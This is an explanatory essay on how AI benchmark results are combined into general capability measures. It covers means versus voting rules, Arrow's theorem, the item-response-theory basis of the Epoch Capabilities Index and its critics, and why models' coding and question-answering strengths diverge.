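How much a weakness in one domain matters depends on how the work combines the domains. If half of a company's jobs are coding tasks and half are questions, the arithmetic mean of a model's two scores is the share of jobs it completes, and A completes more than B. If every job instead needs both a correct answer and a working program, and success at one is independent of success at the other, A completes 0.90 × 0.50, or 45%, of the jobs and B completes 45.5%. The geometric mean always ranks models in the same order as the product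 of their scores. If each job is either coding or a question and the company can use both models, it can complete 80% of the jobs by sending the coding to A and the questions to B.

The bottleneck argument therefore holds for some uses, but it does not justify applying the same penalty to all of them. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing despite scoring zero for memory storage.

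Fourati also supports the coherence-based scores by comparing them with results on difficult benchmarks. GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58% to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another setting. GPT-4's score of 7% is close to its roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because each comparison uses a different benchmark, and the percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. With easier puzzles, GPT-5's result could have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

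Critics could fairly object that penalising imbalance is also a value judgment. Fourati limited the exponents to the range from −1 to 1 because more extreme ones reflect little except the weakest score, and gave every exponent in that range equal weight. But the arithmetic mean is not neutral either, because it lets a point gained in one domain fully offset a point lost in another. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the arithmetic mean alongside the stricter measure.

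The full curve is more informative than the area under it because it shows when the choice of exponent changes the ranking. Fourati also plotted curves for four models on 17 benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro led at every exponent from −1 to 1. GPT-5.1 ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.5 by arithmetic mean (58.2% to 56.5%) but below it by geometric mean (39.7% to 42.3%).

One benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, causes that reversal. It tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen, and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 leads on both means. The geometric mean also exaggerates small differences near zero. On the hardest mathematics test in the set, the scores were 1.0% and 1.6%, a difference that affects the geometric mean as much as one between 50% and 80%.

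### Benchmarks as voters

A designer can avoid comparing scores on different scales by using only the order of the models on each benchmark. Each benchmark's ranking then counts as a ballot, and the designer chooses a voting rule to combine the ballots. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of the 17 benchmarks, so it wins a majority vote. It loses one vote for its poor result on ScreenSpot-Pro, however large the margin.

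If each benchmark counts as one vote in the two-model example, A wins coding and B wins question answering, so they tie regardless of the size of each lead. A common voting rule, the mean win rate, ranks models by how often they beat other models across all the benchmarks. Under this rule, adding a third model can break the tie even if it is not a serious contender and A's and B's scores stay the same. Suppose model C scores 0.60 on both tests. B beats C twice and A beats it only once, so B now leads by three wins to two. If C instead scores 0.70 on coding and 0.40 on question answering, A leads by three wins to two.

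Comparing models in pairs, with the winner being the model that scores higher on more tests, avoids this problem but can produce a cycle. With C at 0.60 on both tests, the ranking is A, B, C on coding and B, C, A on question answering. Suppose the ranking on a mathematics test is C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no model comes first.

Both problems occur with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined MMLU results from HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, treating accuracy, speed and length of output as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. A search of other sets of three measures found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. On world history, the paper ranked 15 models by their average position. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate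 than all of them, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such problems are unavoidable if a voting rule has to work in every possible case. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, adapted his theorem to benchmarks. Given at least three models and several benchmarks, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

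- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every benchmark ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how each benchmark orders those two, so adding a third model cannot reverse it.
- No single benchmark decides every comparison regardless of the others.

The mean win rate violates the fourth condition, and pairwise majority voting violates the second. The theorem does not imply that these problems will arise with every set of benchmarks, or that overall rankings are never useful. Relaxing any of the conditions may make a satisfactory rule possible.

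Gordienko and colleagues relax the first condition, because real measures do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Majority voting cannot produce cycles, for example, if the number of measures is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Across 198,702 combinations of models, measures and MMLU subjects, majority voting produced a ranking without cycles 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

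That success rate depends heavily on which measures are used as voters. With three measures of accuracy, cycles never occurred. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, majority voting produced a consistent ranking only 80.84% of the time. The accuracy measures are nearly identical, differing mainly in how strictly they match the text of an answer, so their agreement is unsurprising. The restriction is least likely to hold when the voters measure very different things, which is when a general index would need it most. If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a shortlist of models that each beat every model not on it.

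Using scores is another way around Arrow's theorem, because scores contain more information than rankings. Arrow believed that comparing one person's welfare with another's "has no meaning", so his theorem does not use such comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the economist Amartya Sen argued that comparable measurements of welfare could be a legitimate basis for social decisions. The arithmetic mean similarly treats benchmark scores from different domains as comparable. It gives A 0.700 and B 0.675 whether or not C is included, and it never produces a cycle.

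The arithmetic mean makes sense only if a gain of 0.10 on coding is worth a known amount on question answering. Combining scores avoids Arrow's theorem only if they share a common unit, which raw benchmark scores lack. The geometric mean requires weaker assumptions, because multiplying all the coding scores by the same positive number leaves its ranking unchanged. However, it requires a meaningful zero on each test, and correcting for guessing moves that zero.

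### Diversity, stability and manipulation

If B lost to A on both tests, no positive weights could put B first. The weights matter only because the tests disagree. Zhang and Hardt measured how such disagreement affects real benchmarks. They calculated each benchmark's diversity on a scale where 0 means all tasks rank the models identically and 1 means the rankings are effectively random. They then used an algorithm to search for the irrelevant changes that would most disrupt the overall ranking.

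For seven benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change was replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their expected order. In the two-model example, randomising the results of more than a fifth of the coding items would reduce A's lead on coding to less than 0.20 and put B ahead. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, the irrelevant change was adding weaker models.

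More diverse benchmarks generally had less stable rankings. The correlation between diversity and the change in ranking was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks are similar to each other, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change moved one of its 28 models by about nine places. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks are more varied, had a diversity of 0.82, and one of its 100 models moved by about 85 places.

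These are worst cases, and the search could randomise about 99% of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task. When at least half of the answers had to stay intact, the largest move on the Open LLM Leaderboard was still about 45 places. The correlation was weaker, at 0.77, when Zhang and Hardt measured the largest move by any model instead of the change in the whole ranking. A general metric is especially prone to this instability because it needs varied tasks to cover every domain.

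Developers can exploit a benchmark's aggregation rule by training a model on test data. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). On a suite of 24 tasks with results for 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the mean win rate. They assumed that training on one task would not improve performance on any other, so the real numbers could be lower. The mean win rate was the hardest rule to manipulate this way, but under that rule adding a weak model can also reorder the leaders.

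On leaderboards where people choose between answers, voters may disagree because some prefer concise replies and others warm ones. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers a user who tries only the three highest-ranked models. If the majority's favourites fill all three places, a large minority may like none of them, so the paper draws on voting rules that give sizeable groups fair representation near the top.

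## Placing different tests on one difficulty scale

Averages and voting rules compare models that have taken the same tests, but models released several years apart rarely have. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score too high for the test to distinguish them. Testers then move to harder benchmarks, on which older models would score almost nothing. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 92% of the school word problems in GSM8K but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME competition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 91% of the OTIS problems. By then FrontierMath, where it scored 27%, was the more informative test.

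A chart of mathematical progress from 2023 to 2025 needs all three tests, so it also needs a way to convert results on one into results on another. Specialists in educational testing call this linking.

### Students who sat different exams

Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Suppose Anna scores 73% on an easy exam and Clara scores 73% on a hard one. We can't tell from their marks alone how much their abilities differ. But suppose Ben sits both exams and scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. His ability is the same in both, so the difference between his marks measures how much harder the second exam is.

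Item response theory (IRT) turns this reasoning into numbers. It estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, two units to 88% and three units to 95%.

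If the easy exam has a difficulty of 0, Anna's ability is 1 and Ben's is 2. Ben scored 50% on the hard exam, so its difficulty is also 2, and Clara's 73% on it gives her an ability of 3. The method also predicts results for exams the pupils never sat. Clara would score about 95% on the easy exam, and Anna about 27% on the hard one.

These estimates all depend on Ben's scores. If he had been ill on the day of the hard exam and scored 27%, the exam's estimated difficulty would be 3 and Clara's estimated ability would be 4, even though her answers were the same. Examiners therefore want many pupils in Ben's position, with marks that aren't close to zero or full marks.

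### The formula behind the index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method with AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it now draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

- m is the model and b is the benchmark.
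- C_m is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic function.

The slope is the main addition to the example of the three pupils. It is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one can do most of them, and shallow when the tasks vary widely in difficulty.

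Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while the original ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML the exponent is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI it is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives 72%.

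| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models with an ECI near 145 better than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. Between an ECI of 160 and one of 170, the formula predicts that scores rise from 96% to 99% on ARC-AGI and from 76% to 88% on WeirdML.

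### Fitting the scale

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. It doesn't use release dates, developers or the amount of computing used in training.

The current version uses Bayesian statistics. It starts from a wide range of possible values for every capability and difficulty, then gives more weight to the combinations that would make the observed scores likely. This gives each model a distribution of plausible capabilities. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, and the 90% credible interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. If the formula and the starting assumptions are right, the model's capability has a 90% chance of lying inside the interval.

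Real scores scatter around the curve, and some benchmarks are noisier than others. Epoch AI allows for this with

standard deviation = 2 × s_b × √(μ × (1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and s_b is the scatter on benchmark b when μ is 50%. If s_b is 10 percentage points, the scatter falls to about 4 points when the expected score is 95%, since there is little room left above it. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores, after normalisation, lie between 10% and 90%.

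The scores alone cannot fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the gaps between them stay the same. Halving all capabilities and difficulties while doubling all slopes doesn't change them either. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These anchors have no uncertainty, and every other uncertainty interval describes a position relative to them. Both anchors are AI models, so no value on the scale represents an average person, an expert or AGI.

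### The founding study

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the method. The researchers were from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the work. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table.

Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks under consistent conditions. Results for the other 33 came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same harness for every model. When a model had several results under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. They left out models with three or fewer scores and fitted the same formula by least squares, which minimizes the squared prediction errors. This is simpler than the Bayesian method.

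Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a raw score of 1.81, and GPT-5, with 2.65, anchor the scale at 130 and 150. One raw unit is therefore worth 20 / 0.84, or about 23.8 points, which puts GPT-4, with a raw score of 1.60, at 125. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for GPT-4 is 126.2.

To check the fit, Ho and colleagues compared the formula's predicted scores with the actual ones using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the benchmark's average score. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. That is a good result for a formula that describes each model with one number, though some models' scores differed from the predictions in consistent ways, such as Claude models' scores on coding.

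The same scores were used to estimate the capabilities, so these figures show how well one number summarises existing results and are weaker evidence about new tests. The formula cannot predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken, because the benchmark's difficulty and slope are unknown.

Ho and colleagues assume that a single number can cleanly capture a model's capability, though they write that this is "of course not the case". They adopted the assumption because few people had tried to join benchmarks in this way and they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. They also suspect that the scale overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so most available scores sit on the flat bottom of the curve, where large differences in capability barely change the score.

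### Values in September 2026

Epoch AI analysed the index as it stood on 1 September 2026, two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra. The leading model of each of several companies, with some others for comparison, had these values:

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
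| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | August 2026 | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | August 2026 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
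| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |

The top four models score within 1.5 points of each other, with intervals about six points wide, so the table is poor evidence for their order but much better evidence that all four are ahead of GPT-5.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. At the faster rate, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 equals about four and a half months of progress.

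A model's ECI can also change after publication. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so a new result for one model can slightly change the values of others. Some changes are larger. In an earlier fit with 147 models, Kimi K2 had an ECI of 134.9, behind GPT-4.5 at 136.5. By September 2026, Kimi K2 had risen to 140.6, ahead of GPT-4.5 at 137.6. Kimi K2 gained these 5.7 points without any new release, and the gain equals about five months of progress at the current rate. New test results, new benchmarks or changes to the fit could each have contributed.

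### What one point is worth

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. A scale with equal steps is called an interval scale.

Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the formula rather than from the models. The scores supply an order, and the logistic curve then determines how far apart to place the models. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well. If three models score 50%, 90% and 98.8% on the same test, the distances between them depend on the curve:

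| Curve | Distance from 50% to 90% | Distance from 90% to 98.8% | Later distance as a share of the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 | 2.20 | 100% |
| Based on the bell curve (probit) | 1.28 | 0.97 | 76% |
| Asymmetric (complementary log-log) | 1.20 | 0.65 | 54% |

Each curve has its own unit, so only the last column can be compared across rows. Progress looks steady with the logistic curve and appears to slow by almost half with the asymmetric one. The order of the models is the same in every row.

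Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. Models' ranks, which ignore the distances between them, still correlate at about 0.97 with the ECI, so a chart of either has much the same shape. The more serious problem is that the formula gives every benchmark the same curve, only shifted and stretched. If progress were slowing but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the one before, scores on the new tests could keep climbing at the usual pace. The formula can distinguish this from steady progress only because it assumes that all the curves have the same shape.

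Statisticians can relax that assumption with Mokken scaling, which lets the curves take different shapes but gives only an order of AI models, without the distances between them. The Rasch model is the opposite extreme and requires every test item to have the same slope. Under it, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every item, so the steps are equal in terms of those odds. Lewis argues that the ability people care about could still grow faster or slower than the odds do.

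Education researchers face the same problem in vertical scaling, which links the tests of successive school years to measure how much children learn. Depending on the method, the linked scale may be compressed or spread out, and Lewis notes that there is little evidence for which version is right. Education researchers also have far more data. A question bank may contain hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of people, whereas the ECI has a few dozen benchmarks and around 200 models.

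Epoch AI accepts part of the objection. It says that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves and warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete. But Epoch AI still treats a change in the trend's slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. That inference is valid only if ECI points are equal steps, which Lewis disputes.

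### Who chooses the benchmarks

The ECI reflects only the tests that go into it. Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out tests that report Elo ratings, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues describe their set of benchmarks as diverse but probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. A model that excels at one specialised kind of work may get a low ECI score.

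How questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects the ECI. Ordinary IRT uses the result on each question, but the ECI uses one average score per benchmark because question-level results are often unavailable. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, therefore counts as a single item. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

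Developers also influence the data. Some results come from their own reports, which may include only flattering scores. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish results good or bad. It has no similar remedy for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind.

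The choice of tests can also affect the apparent speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models improved by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the change to the rise of reasoning models and developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

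Lewis suggests another explanation. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. This could make an index rise faster even if no skill were improving faster. For example, if models gain 10 units a year in reasoning and 4 in knowledge, a simple average of equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge tests rises by 7 units a year. If three-quarters of the tests are about reasoning, the average rises by 8.5.

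If the mix of tests shifted in this way, newer benchmarks should separate models more sharply. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards do, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, or about twice as steep without a setting that pulls the estimates together. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in other data and found one in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's measurements of task length, but not in WeirdML. Lewis takes the WeirdML result as support for this explanation, because WeirdML is a single test and so has no shift from old benchmarks to new ones.

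Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration in reasoning would produce many of the same patterns. A change might also not show up on one test with an unusually shallow slope, even if it appears on others. In the founding study, Ho and colleagues ran their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and on average it reported one 38% of the time. On real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just below their threshold of a doubling. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which should then be confirmed with other evidence.

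### How firmly the tests connect

Linking an older test to a newer one depends on models that have taken both, and such models are often scarce. In the data Epoch AI published for its three mathematics benchmarks, five model versions had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. They scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. No model version had scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath.

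Scores so close to 0% or 100% provide little information about distance on the ECI scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 ECI points, while going from 1% to 2% adds 3.3, so a single lucky answer near the bottom can change the estimate a lot. The example shows how weak a direct link between tests can be, although the index doesn't depend on those five models alone, since other benchmarks also connect the older tests to the newer ones.

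Costa measured two such links between an old test and its successor, using the equation

g(Y_new) = α + β × g(Y_old) + ε

Here Y_old and Y_new are a model's results on the two tests, α is a constant, ε is the remaining error, and g is the mathematical scale on which the analyst compares them. If the slope β is 1, the new test shifts every result by the same amount on that scale. Otherwise, it also stretches or shrinks the differences between models.

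Six models had results on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The slope depended heavily on the scale:

| Scale used to compare the scores | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Log-odds (logit), as in the ECI | 0.98 |
| Bell curve (probit) | 1.04 |
| Plain percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 |

These slopes lead to different predictions. Suppose a model scores 80% on MMLU and 50% on MMLU-Pro, and its successor scores 90% on MMLU. The link based on plain percentages predicts that the successor will score 63% on MMLU-Pro, while the log-odds link predicts 69%. Costa considers log-odds and the bell curve natural choices for scores that must fall between 0% and 100%, but says neither is uniquely correct.

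MMLU-Pro also differs from MMLU in its questions, answer options and required reasoning, so Costa treats this comparison as a stress test. The other link is between two versions of METR's estimates of time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Seven models had results on both the original and revised sets of tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the revised estimates against the original ones was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A series of models whose time horizon grew sixteenfold on the original tasks would therefore show about a 28-fold increase on the revised ones.

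With so few models, even these slopes are uncertain. Costa calculates that a slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for the difference to be reliably detected with this many models in common. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 common models. Costa also treats the results on the old test as free of error, which they are not.

Costa proposes planning the overlap in advance. Before retiring a benchmark, testers would run both the old and new versions on models from different families and from the whole range of scores. Keeping some questions the same in both versions would serve a similar purpose. Either approach would cost money and require old models to remain available, which is easier to guarantee for open-weight models than for models a company can withdraw.

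### The case for a rough common scale

Using separate tests would not avoid these problems. Someone who plots raw percentages also assumes that equal steps on the chart mean equal progress, and that assumption fails badly near 100%. A chart of MMLU alone would show progress almost stopping in 2024, when the leading models' scores bunched together near the top, even though FrontierMath scores rose from 0% for GPT-4o, a leading model that year, to 27% for GPT-5 the following year. The ECI captures that improvement because it gives weight to tests that can still separate the models.

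Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents the ability to track trends over longer periods as one of the index's main advantages. A common scale also allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test, which no average or vote could provide. The founding study used existing results and fitted them in a few seconds, whereas leaderboards based on human preferences need a steady supply of new votes. Epoch AI publishes the code, so critics can change the benchmarks or the curve and see how the results change. Lewis's finding about the slopes of newer benchmarks came from this kind of re-examination.

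Defenders and critics largely agree on how models rank. Ho and colleagues report that their rankings broadly match the experience of people who use the models, and Lewis agrees that higher scores usually indicate a better model. The ECI is better than any saturated test for judging whether the best systems are still improving, or whether one model is clearly ahead of another. The claim that progress doubled in speed in 2024 is much less certain, because it also depends on the curve, the mix of benchmarks and the links between them.

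Using more than one dimension can restore some of the lost detail. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with human baselines and four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks independently), and older question-answering tests. In this version, models have passed every group of people in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts are still ahead in fluid intelligence. The human baselines are not yet stable, however. Four of the ten runs of the analysis settled on a different solution, which moved the projected dates for overtaking people by a few months to several years.

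Epoch AI publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index, the ECI. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using these values to follow long-term progress within a domain. Epoch AI calculates them using benchmark difficulties from the general index, so they show how far a model's results in one domain differ from its overall level at a given time.

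## Why coding and question-answering results diverge

Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were half a point apart on the ECI but far apart on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap may have come from the harness, but other differences between models recur across many tests and are more likely to come from training.

### Where the leading models are strong and weak

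Because percentages on two tests have no common unit, GPT-6 Astra's higher score on FrontierMath than on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't show that it is better at mathematics than at using a computer. Human results on the same tests give a clearer picture. The four-axis version of the ECI includes such results, and on science questions the best models are well ahead of experts in the field:

| Test | Best model | Experts in the field |
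|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.6% | 81.2% |
| WMDP Biology (hazardous knowledge) | 87.5% | 60.5% |
| WMDP Chemistry (hazardous knowledge) | 80.9% | 43.3% |

Much of this lead comes from the range of facts models can recall. A chemist who has worked on polymers for twenty years has little reason to remember the details of other branches of chemistry, whereas a model has been trained on text about all of them. On tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software or completing freelance projects, the best models had only just matched capable non-specialists by late August 2026. They were probably ahead of the average person on abstract puzzles but still behind experts.

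Models can score very low when they have to carry out a task, as they have on a benchmark of realistic legal assignments from Harvey, a company that makes software for lawyers. Todd (2026) reports in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the assignments in March 2026, and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

The order of models also changes from one domain to another. Ho and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing each model's actual scores with the scores that their index predicts from its overall capability. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

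Those models date from 2025, and a newer model from the same company may have a different profile. But the pattern extends beyond one pair of tests. Dhar and colleagues compared models on question answering, programming, and extracting names and other details from text. They found that a high ARC-AGI score did not translate into reliable performance across these practical tasks.

### What each stage of training rewards

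Performance on question-answering tests depends heavily on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A model can easily recall a fact that appears in thousands of documents but may struggle to recall one from a single obscure paper. The mix of text therefore affects what the model is good at. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* by training small models with and without computer code. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%, and coding performance by a factor of up to 12.

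Reinforcement learning then rewards successful attempts, and it works best when a computer can check the result. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program and two of them pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt is 0.75 above average and each failed one is 0.25 below. In a common form of the method, training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight fail, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

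This procedure can teach skills that apply to many programs, such as reproducing a fault before trying to fix it, but it is much less useful for teaching facts. A model that has never seen an obscure chemist's year of birth can only guess it, and rewarding a lucky guess teaches the model only that one fact. Reinforcement learning can still teach the model to search for the answer or decline to guess, but a test will not measure either improvement if it forbids searching and gives no credit for declining.

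Many kinds of work have no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. It may take years to find out whether the choice was good, so a developer cannot run the attempt thousands of times and reward the best results.

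Coding tasks also require more steps than questions do. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Raising the success rate to 99.9% per step would hardly change its score on single questions, but it would raise the completion rate on the long task to 90%. If the model instead stays at 99% but notices and corrects half of its mistakes, it effectively fails on 0.5% of the steps and completes the task 61% of the time. A model that gets modestly better at checking its own work can therefore improve a lot at coding while its question-answering scores stay the same.

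Developers also choose what to train for. A company whose customers are mostly programmers has good reason to spend more of its budget on coding tasks, and one that sells image search has good reason to spend more on vision. Ho and colleagues consider the residuals weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on tasks that combine text with images. The same residuals could also result from an accident of the training data or a harness that suited one company's models.

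### Does training in one domain help in others?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that developers had trained further for reasoning. The tests covered mathematics, science questions, coding, planning by agents, and following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains, so developers' choices about what to train for still matter.

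Such a comparison can't isolate the cause, because the models differed in many ways besides their mathematical training. Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on one model, Qwen3-14B, using only mathematics problems. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The reinforcement learning version generalised well to other domains, while the fine-tuned version often lost some of its general abilities.

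The difference may come from how much each method changes the model. Huan and colleagues found that imitation substantially changed the model's internal representations and word choice, while reinforcement learning largely preserved them. Imitation trains a model to reproduce text from another source, including habits that may not suit other tasks. Reinforcement learning selects among answers the model can already produce, so it disturbs less of what the model has learned.

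How well the gains transfer also depends on the domain being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text used for the first stage of training, improved readily with reinforcement learning in other domains. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved meaningfully only when models trained on the same kind of problem.

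These experiments used open models far smaller than frontier models, and transfer may be stronger in larger ones. But they show that a rise in mathematics scores is not enough to predict how a model will perform on other work. Two models may make equal gains in mathematics through different methods, and one may become worse at following instructions while the other improves.

### The evidence for a general factor

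Partial transfer is compatible with the well-established finding that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists attribute a similar pattern in people to a general factor. Researchers have looked for such a factor in language models since at least 2023, and different studies have found different numbers of factors.

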